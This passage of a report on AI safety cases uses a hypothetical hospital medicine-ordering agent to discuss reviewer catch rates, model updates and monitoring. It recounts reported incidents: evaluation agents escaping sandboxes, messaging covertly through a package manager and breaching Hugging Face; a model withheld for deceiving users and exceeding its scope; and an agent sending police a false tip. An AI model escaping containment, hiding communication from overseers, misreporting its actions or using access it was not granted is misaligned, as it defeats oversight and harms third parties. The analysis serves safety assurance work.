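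When the agent is stopped, orders pile up and doctors complain, so a junior pharmacist with written authority to stop it may be reluctant to do so, especially in what Kroll and colleagues call a culture of "no bad news". The hospital would learn more from a past case in which somebody stopped the agent unnecessarily and their manager supported them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not covered. OpenAI wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before it restored limited access. This is good evidence that the company will stop a model it has reason to doubt, but weaker evidence of what one person would do alone on a night shift.

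Boeing's 737 MAX-8 aircraft shows why an organisation needs an independent safety function. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the aircraft. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff and incentives for "curmudgeons", their term for people who criticise everything. A curmudgeon at the hospital might object if the project team borrowed another hospital's figures for how well pharmacists catch errors.

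### Staffing and the catch rate

Suppose a pharmacist takes three minutes to check an order. Checking the agent's 200 daily orders then takes 10 pharmacist-hours, and checking 2,000 would take 100. These daily totals don't account for busy periods. If 60 of the 200 orders arrive between nine and eleven in the morning, a single pharmacist can check only 40 of them by eleven. The pharmacist could check all 60 by spending two minutes on each, but an error rate measured at three minutes per order would no longer apply.

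To measure how well the check works, the hospital plants 60 dangerous orders among the real ones. The pharmacists stop 54 of them, a catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%.

The hospital can now work out how much evidence it needs about the agent. Let *c* be the fraction of orders that pharmacists check, chosen at random, and *r* their catch rate on those orders. The fraction of dangerous orders that gets past them is

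*m* = 1 − *cr*

As before, the agent's own rate of dangerous orders, *p*, must satisfy

*p* × *m* ≤ 1/730,000

By the 3/*n* rule for clean trials, the hospital needs

*n* ≈ 3 × 730,000 × *m* = 2.19 million × (1 − *cr*)

| Orders checked | Catch rate on those orders | Share of all dangerous orders caught | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 2.19 million |
| 5%, at random | 90% | 4.5% | 2.09 million |
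| All | 80% | 80% | 438,000 |
| All | 90% | 90% | 219,000 |
| All | 95% | 95% | 109,500 |

If the hospital counts on a 90% catch rate, it needs a tenth as many trials. That is still three years' worth of orders, but it is no longer absurd. A careful hospital would use the bottom of the catch rate's confidence interval and run 438,000 trials. Even then, it could claim only 92.5% confidence in the result without further argument. There is up to a 2.5% chance that the exercise overstated the pharmacists' catch rate by enough to put the true rate below the interval, and up to a 5% chance that the trials made the agent look safer than it is.

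Checking a random 5% of orders instead of all of them would cut checking time from 10 hours a day to half an hour, but the hospital would have to run nearly 1.9 million more clean trials. Giving an agent more autonomy means the safety case must rely less on staff checks and more on evidence about the model. In this case, it would need almost as much of that evidence as if no pharmacist checked the orders at all.

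A growing workload can have the same effect, even if nobody decides to give the agent more autonomy. Suppose the agent's work rises to 2,000 orders a day and the hospital still tolerates only one seriously harmful order in ten years. The limit becomes one seriously harmful order in 7.3 million. With 100 pharmacist-hours a day, the hospital could check every order and would need 2.19 million clean trials. If it kept the original 10 hours, pharmacists could check a tenth of the orders and would catch 9% of the dangerous ones, so the hospital would need about 19.9 million trials. That is 91 times the original 219,000, although the model, the pharmacists and the procedure for checking an order are the same.

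A 5% sample is more useful for measuring the agent's error rate than for protecting patients. The hospital would examine 3,650 orders a year, and if none were dangerous, that would put the error rate below about 1 in 1,200. OpenAI also uses random samples for measurement in its own monitoring, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*. Lightweight detectors first examine a model's internal activity and pass on whatever looks suspicious. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what the detectors did not flag, because it is still assessing whether they can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

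### Automation bias and rare errors

Research on how people use automation gives several reasons to think that the pharmacists' true catch rate is below 90%. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to look less hard for evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid monitored the task less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted them.

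Experienced reviewers seem to be misled less often by an AI system's wrong suggestions, but they are still misled often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Pharmacists may well do better, since choosing the exact category for a mammogram is a finer judgement than rejecting a dangerous dose. Still, the results suggest that the hospital should take its planted errors from the agent's own failures and attach the sort of explanation the agent would give, because misplaced decimal points typed in by an engineer would probably be easier to catch.

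People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the hospital planted its 60 errors over two days, about one order in eight would be dangerous and the pharmacists would soon be expecting errors. Over six months the rate would be about one in 600, which is more realistic but still far higher than the agent's real error rate should be.

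The hospital could avoid this problem by running the exercise permanently. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, both to keep screeners alert and to measure their performance. If pharmacists always work with about one planted error in 600 orders and cannot tell planted errors from real ones, the measured catch rate describes their normal work. The software must hold back every planted order that a pharmacist approves, or the exercise would endanger patients.

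The hospital should also compare the pharmacists' individual results. Suppose that six pharmacists each saw ten planted errors, and the night pharmacist missed six while the others missed none. The average catch rate would be 90%, but the night pharmacist's would be only 40%. The hospital also needs to count the correct orders that pharmacists reject, since a pharmacist who rejected every order would catch every planted error but delay every patient's treatment.

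Kroll and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust the formula. Organisations often calculate risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components, assume that each is low, and then ignore the result. They also tend to leave out maintenance, including keeping up procedures that have come to seem unnecessary. A pharmacist who has approved 20,000 good orders in a row may be less attentive than one who took part in the first exercise. If the true catch rate fell to 50%, the hospital would need about 1.1 million clean trials, five times what it had planned. The hospital therefore needs to keep measuring the catch rate for as long as it uses the agent.

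### READY and the choice of what to review

The table assumes that the hospital picks orders to check at random. It could catch more dangerous orders by checking those most likely to be wrong. Suppose a rule selected 5% of orders, and these included 60% of the dangerous ones. If the pharmacist caught 90% of the dangerous orders selected, they would stop 54% of all dangerous orders in half an hour a day, and the number of clean trials needed would fall to about a million.

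Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to find and test rules of this kind. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), evaluates the agent and its human reviewers as one system. It has three phases:

1. The testers run the agent on representative cases and record whether it succeeded, by whatever standard suits the work. The standard can cover how the agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself.
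2. They use these records to compare oversight policies, which are rules for when a person steps in. They choose the cheapest policy that meets a target for reliability.
3. They freeze that policy and test it on cases that they did not use to choose it. The agent qualifies only if the new results support the target statistically.

The third phase guards against a policy that fits the first set of cases by luck. If the hospital tried 100 rules on last year's orders, the best one would probably look better than it was.

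Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, the agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. The hospital then has to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician. A buyer who compared accuracy alone would have seen almost no difference between GPT-5.4, which answered 72.8% of cases correctly on its own, and Sonnet 5, which answered 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, the system using GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases for human review, while the one using Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%.

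If the medicine agents differed in the same way, the hospital's pharmacists would check about 78 orders a day with one agent and 59 with the other, a difference of nearly an hour's work. But the results cannot support a claim about rare, serious harm. A target of 76% is far from one failure in 730,000, and even a perfect record on 750 cases would leave an upper bound of 1 in 250 on the failure rate. An agent's stated confidence is least useful for the errors that worry the hospital most. An agent that misreads an abbreviation may be just as confident as when it reads one correctly, and its order would then go out without review.

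READY also leaves the hospital to find out how well its pharmacists catch errors. The person who sets up the evaluation supplies a model of human oversight, along with the target and the costs, so the quality of the reviewers is an assumption in the calculation. An optimistic assumption would make the whole system look more reliable than it is. Where people review finished work, testers can replay the agent's saved results under many different policies, but this cannot show whether a tired pharmacist would have noticed an error. The hospital would have to measure that in its exercises and include the result, with its uncertainty, in the specification.

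### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no permission to use the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted internally, and they used it to exchange messages and later to escape. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

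The incident is useful for testing organisational claims because OpenAI published a detailed account of what its staff noticed. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, they left messages in Artifactory and reached the internet. | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents on the internet. |
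| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to Artifactory. | A security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 4–8 July | They overloaded Artifactory until it failed. After OpenAI rebuilt it, they reached the internet again and made a new message board. | The security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt Artifactory. OpenAI resumed the evaluations. |
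| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19–21 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. | Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluation runs. It made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July. |

In June, the alarm worked and reached people who correctly identified its source. OpenAI might have passed a readiness test that measured only the time from alarm to human attention. Staff then made the mistake of letting the evaluation run, and OpenAI began stopping the runs 22 days later. An exercise for the hospital should therefore continue until somebody makes a decision, and its score should depend on whether that decision was right.

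Another problem is that an organisation can have the information it needs while the person in charge does not. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. OpenAI says that an internal team had seen this, but that the leaders of the July response did not appreciate that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. Both accounts can be true. Kroll and colleagues describe the same pattern at NASA before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, when some people in its scattered teams and contractors knew about the danger that destroyed the shuttle.

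The security team's repair also happened to erase the message board, which was the sign of a problem that OpenAI's leaders did not know they had, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations. A hospital could easily restart an agent without knowing about a problem, too. One pharmacist might notice in March that the agent had twice confused two patients with the same surname, and tell only the ward manager. In April the ordering system slows down, engineers restart it, and the agent goes back to work because the system is running normally again. To prevent this, the hospital could require a named person to collect recent reports from every ward before approving a restart. It could test this by planting a report on one ward and timing how long it takes to reach that person.

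The workload may have contributed. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the amount of data that evaluations produce. The models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Another employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. When escapes become routine maintenance, an on-call engineer has less reason to treat the next one as an emergency. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, a term Diane Vaughan used in her study of the Challenger disaster.

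The June alarm looks more obvious in hindsight than it was on the night, and OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But an organisation that writes "staff will stop the evaluation if agents leave their sandbox" in a safety case is making a prediction, and on this evidence that prediction would have been false for the evaluations OpenAI ran that summer.

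Models from companies other than OpenAI also got into real systems. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases from their own pre-release tests in the following weeks, and a review by Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access during cyber evaluations. A company can learn what happened by reviewing old records, but to show that it is ready to run an agent, it has to show that somebody would notice in time to intervene.

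Being ready also includes promptly telling the people affected. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not communicate until around 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, and by then Hugging Face had called in the FBI. The Philadelphia police did not hear until October about the false tip that Anthropic's agent had submitted in July. The hospital could also rehearse this by timing how long staff take to identify every patient whose medicine the agent ordered on a given day and telephone their wards.

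### Response times after July

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, according to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI reports that the monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not active during the July evaluations.

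The replay is encouraging evidence about the alarm, but the result is OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also ran the test on an incident it already knew about. While investigating that incident, the company used hindsight to make a monitor better at finding the behaviour that had occurred. If the system in the replay benefited from that work, its success reveals little about how well it would detect a new kind of escape. A replay also cannot test whether staff would act on an alarm. On-call engineers had an alarm in June, two weeks before the breach, and an alarm 30 hours before the breach would have prevented it only if somebody had acted.

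An incident in September provides better evidence because the people involved were not expecting it. During a training run, a model used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its most advanced models while it strengthened the containment. Measured response times like these belong in the right-hand column of the hospital's table.

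These are still OpenAI's own figures from a single event, and the 18 minutes cover only the time until a person started looking, with the run stopped later. The figures also concern detection, whereas the safety case would have claimed that the model could not reach the internet. OpenAI has identified the DNS flaw as the route, but a quick response doesn't explain why nobody had found the flaw beforehand, when agents had escaped from another environment that was meant to be isolated two months earlier. A safety case would need to treat containment and response as separate claims, because the September incident is evidence of good response but weakens the claim of containment.

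OpenAI's stated target is an alert within 30 minutes, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that this time is counted from when the activity reaches the monitoring system. The target would not apply to a run without monitors, so the company also has to show which runs the system covers. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools.

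According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now also halts flagged activity if its teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to continue the evaluation rather than a reason to stop it. The hospital could adopt the same default with little disruption, since doctors can order by hand for an hour while somebody investigates.

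If OpenAI met both 30-minute targets exactly, an agent could act for an hour before anyone stopped it. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours, so an hour would probably have been soon enough in July, but it might be too late for a faster agent.

### The dispute over organisational arguments

Feakins and colleagues think evidence that an organisation is ready to run an AI agent matters more as agents improve. This is their main dispute with Benjamin Hilton and three colleagues, whose 2025 paper *Safety Cases* they read as confining such evidence to less capable systems. The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues has the same short title. Hilton and colleagues argue that safety cases can help demonstrate the safety of advanced AI to decision-makers, and they set out open research questions.

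It would be unfair to treat the view that Feakins and colleagues find there as a firm position. One of the four, Marie Buhl, also helped write AISI's cyber template, and AISI accepted then that a full case might have to cover safety culture. But the view deserves an answer, whoever holds it, because it has a reasonable argument behind it.

When an agent does simple work, a trained person can recognise its mistakes, so good staffing and training prevent a lot of harm. As the agent improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler, so the catch rate *r* in the hospital's formula falls towards zero. The number of clean trials required then rises back towards 2.19 million, no matter how many pharmacists are on duty. On this argument, past some level of capability the safety case has to depend on the model and on technical barriers, and a section on training adds little.

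A safe organisation matters more when an agent is opaque, but staff are still less able to catch errors in such an agent's output. Checking output is only part of their work, however. They also decide what the agent may access, pass on reports of odd behaviour, stop the agent when they are unsure, and hold back releases. They can do most of this without understanding the agent's work in detail. The people at OpenAI who saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet did not need to understand the software flaws involved to know that neither was allowed. The failures were in the June decision and in communication before July, and a better-prepared organisation could have avoided both.

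As agents improve, the catch rate becomes weaker evidence, while evidence about restrictions, reporting and authority to stop the agent becomes more important, because a more capable agent can do more damage while people hesitate. On that second kind of evidence, Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument. But an agent's speed limits how much people can achieve by reacting. If an agent could do serious harm in ten minutes, OpenAI's 18-minute response in September would be too slow, however well the staff had rehearsed. For that agent, the evidence about the organisation would have to show how people decided what it could access and whether anyone was willing to refuse to run it.

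## Keeping a safety case valid when the software changes

The clean trials, planted errors and timed alarms are evidence about one version of the medicine agent, working with the staff on duty at the time. The hospital will want to rely on this evidence next year, when the developer may have replaced the model and half the pharmacists may be new. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, warns that a claim about a deployed system can lapse "without an obvious failure". If that happened here, the agent would still place 200 orders a day and staff would see no change on the wards.

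### What can change under a deployed agent

| What changes | Who controls it | A change the hospital might not hear about |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer | The developer retrains the model but keeps its name. |
| System prompt, the model's standing instructions | The hospital, though a software supplier may add its own | The supplier rewords its part. |
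| Harness | The hospital or its supplier | An automatic update shortens the patient notes that the model receives. |
| Tools | Whoever runs each tool | The publisher of a drug-interaction database removes a warning. |
| Permissions | The hospital's IT department | A technician widens the agent's access to fix an unrelated fault. |
| Other companies' services | Those companies | A document scanner starts reading "µg" (micrograms) as "mg" (milligrams). |
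| Users and staff | The hospital, in part | Doctors write shorter notes because the agent seems to cope with them. |

The model is the most important item and the one the hospital controls least. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. The application's owner therefore can't assume it is still running the version it assessed. The hospital can ask for a fixed version in its contract. It can also run the same few hundred test orders every night and investigate any shift in the results, although this would reveal only fairly large changes.

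People's habits can change without anyone deciding to change them. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. A safety case that assumes drivers respond to the buzzer is then no longer valid, even though the train hasn't changed.

### One update, step by step

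Change-impact analysis means working out which claims and evidence in a safety case are no longer valid after a change. Kelly and McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, divide the work into a damage phase, in which engineers find what the change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it. Suppose the developer tells the hospital that it will replace the medicine agent's model in two weeks. The harness, permissions and staff will stay the same.

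1. **Recognise the change.** Somebody has to realise that the notice affects the safety case. An email to the IT department about "improved performance" might never reach the person who maintains the case.
2. **Find it in the diagram.** The model version is part of the context for every claim about the agent's behaviour, and the trial results are evidence about the old version.
3. **Trace the effects.** Damage to a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims that it supports. Damage to context also spreads downwards, to everything that the author argued within that context. This produces a list of everything the change might affect, and an engineer then decides what it really does affect.
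4. **Choose a repair.** The hospital can weaken a claim, narrow the context or find new evidence.
5. **Rebuild the argument.** The engineer works down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence. A repair can cause damage elsewhere, so the engineer has to trace its effects too.

After step 3, the hospital's list might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Status with the new model |
|---|---|---|
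| The agent's account can order only listed drugs, within a dose limit. | An engineer's test of the account | Survives, because the software that enforces the limits is the same. |
| Wards can order by hand for half a day. | A timed drill | Survives. |
| Pharmacists catch 90% of dangerous orders. | Planted errors copied from the old model's failures | Needs new evidence, because the new model may make different mistakes or explain them more persuasively. |
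| The agent places at most 1 dangerous order in 73,000. | 219,000 clean trials | Suspended, because the trials tested a model that the hospital will no longer use. |
| At most 1 order in 730,000 seriously harms a patient. | The claims above | Suspended, because it depends on a suspended claim. |

Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to record why they think a change has *not* affected something, because a mistake in that judgement could hide the full consequences of the change. For the first row, the engineer might write that a model cannot alter a dose limit in separate software. That is a good reason unless the new model is much better than the old one at breaking into other systems. If it is, the engineer should test the account again.

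A claim can stay valid after a change of model if its evidence already covers anything the model might do. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies this principle to AI systems that run statistical analyses. A new model or prompt requires no further evidence if the system can still choose only among the same permitted analyses and researchers have validated a rule that covers whichever one it picks. The paper also exempts some added checks that can only veto a result. The hospital could not use that exemption, because wrongly blocking an antibiotic can kill a patient.

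The hospital could repair the case by narrowing its context to the restricted list of drugs and doses, under which only 1% of orders could cause serious harm. The new model can then start on the other 99% at once, while doctors place the remaining two orders a day by hand. Meanwhile, testers can try the model on old records of the riskier orders. They would need 21,900 clean trials, or 2,190 if the hospital remeasures the pharmacists' catch rate and finds it is still 90%. At a minute per order, judging 2,190 results would take about 36 hours. The engineer must also trace a side effect of this repair, since a doctor and the agent might now order for the same patient without seeing each other's orders.

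Developers can also build a safety case to withstand changes. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's control system must respond within five seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. When engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests still support the claim, with more than two seconds to spare. The hospital's claim about the error rate lacks this protection because it rests on one kind of evidence and the minimum number of trials.

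*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes default rules for grading how much a change damages the evidence. Each piece of evidence has a list of the components it depends on, marked as critical, relevant or peripheral. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, one to a relevant component requires a retest, and one to a peripheral component requires only a review. These rules would give roughly the results in the hospital's table. Minor changes have milder effects, so the result depends heavily on who decides that a change is minor. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not cover cases where many small changes add up to a large one. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on a real system.

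### A new model every 60 days

Suppose the developer releases a new model every 60 days and the hospital always uses the latest. At 200 orders a day, each model places 12,000 orders before it is replaced. If none of them is dangerous, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1 in 4,000. The hospital needs 1 in 73,000, even after counting the pharmacists' check, so the evidence is about 18 times too weak. Collecting the 219,000 orders needed would take three years, and by then the hospital would be using its nineteenth model.

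The bound of 1 in 4,000 is slightly optimistic because pharmacists may have missed some dangerous orders. If they catch only 90% of them, a record with no catches supports a bound of about 1 in 3,600. A clean record is also weak evidence against a model being bad. A model that placed dangerous orders ten times as often as the hospital can accept would still have about a 19% chance of placing none in 12,000 orders.

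These intervals are realistic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A hospital can skip releases, but only while the developer keeps the old model available.

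Developers have tried to speed up their testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated evaluations to keep up. Automation can speed up tests of the model, but it cannot speed up data collection that depends on patients arriving, or exercises with pharmacists.

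Hospitals could share their records. Nineteen hospitals of the same size would collect 219,000 orders in about 58 days, just before the next model arrived. Two hundred hospitals would need less than a week if they all used the agent in much the same way. Their patients would still be exposed to the new model while the hospitals collected the evidence.

A faster method is to run the new model on three years of old cases and examine only those in which its order differs from the one a pharmacist approved at the time. If 2% of the 219,000 cases differed, somebody would have to judge 4,380 orders. At a minute each, that would take 73 hours, compared with 3,650 hours for all the cases. The method assumes that the approved orders were safe, and a few probably were not. But it makes frequent retesting practical, at least for the accuracy of orders. It cannot test how an agent would respond to an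 obstacle, because old records do not react to the agent's actions.

### Whether a successor is at least as safe

The speed of releases would matter much less if each model were at least as safe as the one before it. The hospital could then add up the clean orders of successive models and reach 219,000 after three years. Developers sometimes make a similar assumption over shorter periods. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one in Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company sets an alert threshold for each dangerous capability it tracks. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level.

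The reviewers object that the developer is meanwhile trying to improve some of the underlying abilities. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, makes it more useful and potentially more dangerous. The reviewers recommend that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear counterexample to the general claim. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests of deception and of staying within its authorised scope. The model did not always report its actions accurately to users. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it could also continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe.

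OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that the model had also improved on "model laziness", a tendency to stop before finishing a task. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. The improvement and the regression may therefore be related, though OpenAI had not yet found the cause.

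The medicine agent could regress in the same way. If a patient's allergy record failed to load, a less persistent model would stop and leave the order to a doctor, whereas a more persistent one might look up the allergy through an account it has no permission to use. Replaying old cases would not reveal this, so for each new model the hospital would have to repeat the trials in which testers block the agent's access to a record.

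One withheld model shows that a successor can be less safe, but not how often this happens. OpenAI found the problem before release, so customers may see fewer regressions than developers do. But a released model may not have improved in every respect. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, completed unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation but did better than Sol in OpenAI's own simulation. The hospital should therefore compare models one hazard at a time. It should also ignore version numbers when it grades a change, because a step from 6 to 6.1 looks minor whether or not it is.

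### The European rule on similarly safe models

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) formalises this comparison. A developer can avoid some duties by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the developer then need not have independent outside evaluators test the new model, and the comparison depends partly on similar benchmark performance. *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers need not publish summaries of their safety documents for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

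The rule makes most sense for a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, uses the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them. This is sensible when the danger is that a model will be too capable, for instance at helping someone make a weapon.

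For the hospital, switching to a smaller model could increase the danger, because it may well make more mistakes with medicines. Haiku 4.5, not an Opus model, sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. A successor to a company's best model is also hard to fit under the rule, since companies usually release one because it performs better. Even two models with identical benchmark scores could differ in honesty or in staying within their scope, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra did.

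### Dynamic safety cases

If a new version may be less safe than the old one, someone has to notice each change and reassess the safety case. Software can do part of this. In a dynamic safety case, engineers connect claims to live data and update the case as the data change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues. In *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building safety-critical systems around their safety cases, engineers choose which parts of a case to connect in this way, and software re-evaluates those parts automatically while the system runs.

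In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and several co-authors proposed such a system for the most advanced AI models. It uses arguments that a computer can check against the current state of the AI system. At the hospital, each trial result could include the version of the model that produced it. Every hour, a program would compare this with the version the agent is using, and suspend the claim about the error rate if the two differed. The check takes little effort, and the hospital should have it even if it automates nothing else. However, because the program compares only version numbers, it would miss the change if the developer altered the model but kept the old number.

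*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed 26 approaches of this kind that researchers had published between 2000 and 2020. Engineers in industry were still updating safety cases by hand, which was expensive and prone to error. Many of the tools marked undamaged parts of a case as damaged, which is safer than missing damaged parts but creates unnecessary work. An early version of the checkable approach was among those that avoided this. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) still found that existing methods give limited guidance on keeping a case up to date during operation.

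Automatic updating can also hide a regression. Some dynamic cases start with an estimate of the risk and revise it as results come in. Suppose the hospital's software counts the old model's 219,000 clean orders as evidence about the new model, which then places one dangerous order in its first 12,000. Laplace's rule adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, so the estimate is 2 in 231,002, or about 1 in 115,500. This is well below the limit of 1 in 73,000, although the new model's own record is 1 in 12,000. Carrying the old evidence forward amounts to assuming that the new model is as safe as the old one. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) makes the general point that engineers need continuing grounds for confidence in the assurance measures themselves.

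### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires manufacturers to use safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to respond, for example by restricting where the vehicles drive.

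Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already occurred, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of harm before it occurs. Relying on lagging indicators alone is unacceptable under the standard. When software changes, the manufacturer must also consider whether the indicators need updating, and must record which configuration produced each set of data.

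For the hospital, the number of patients harmed would be a lagging indicator, while the number of orders that pharmacists reject for any reason, however trivial, could be a leading one. If pharmacists normally reject 1% of orders, that is about 14 a week, and an alarm threshold of 25 would cause a false alarm about once in 200 weeks. If the rejection rate doubled after an update, the count would have about a 75% chance of reaching the threshold in any given week, whereas it would take years to see enough dangerous orders to count.

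However, the number of rejections may not reflect the danger. A new model could make half as many trivial mistakes and twice as many lethal ones, and the indicator would improve. Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even when none of its indicators has crossed its threshold. They suggest adding measurements that test the indicators, such as a count of losses that occurred without warning. This would help the hospital correct a poor indicator, but only after a patient had been harmed. A warning may also come too late to act on, or nobody may find its cause in time.

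### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles have had to allow for frequent updates without assessing each one from scratch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application. If the FDA approves this predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

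A predetermined change control plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A hospital could write a similar plan for its own agent. The chief executive might agree in advance that the pharmacy can adopt a new version of the model if it passes the comparison with old cases, the pharmacists' catch rate stays at 90%, and the agent stops when testers block its access to a record. A new tool or a wider drug list would need a new decision. Setting these conditions before anybody has seen the new model makes it harder to lower the standard for a version that everyone likes.

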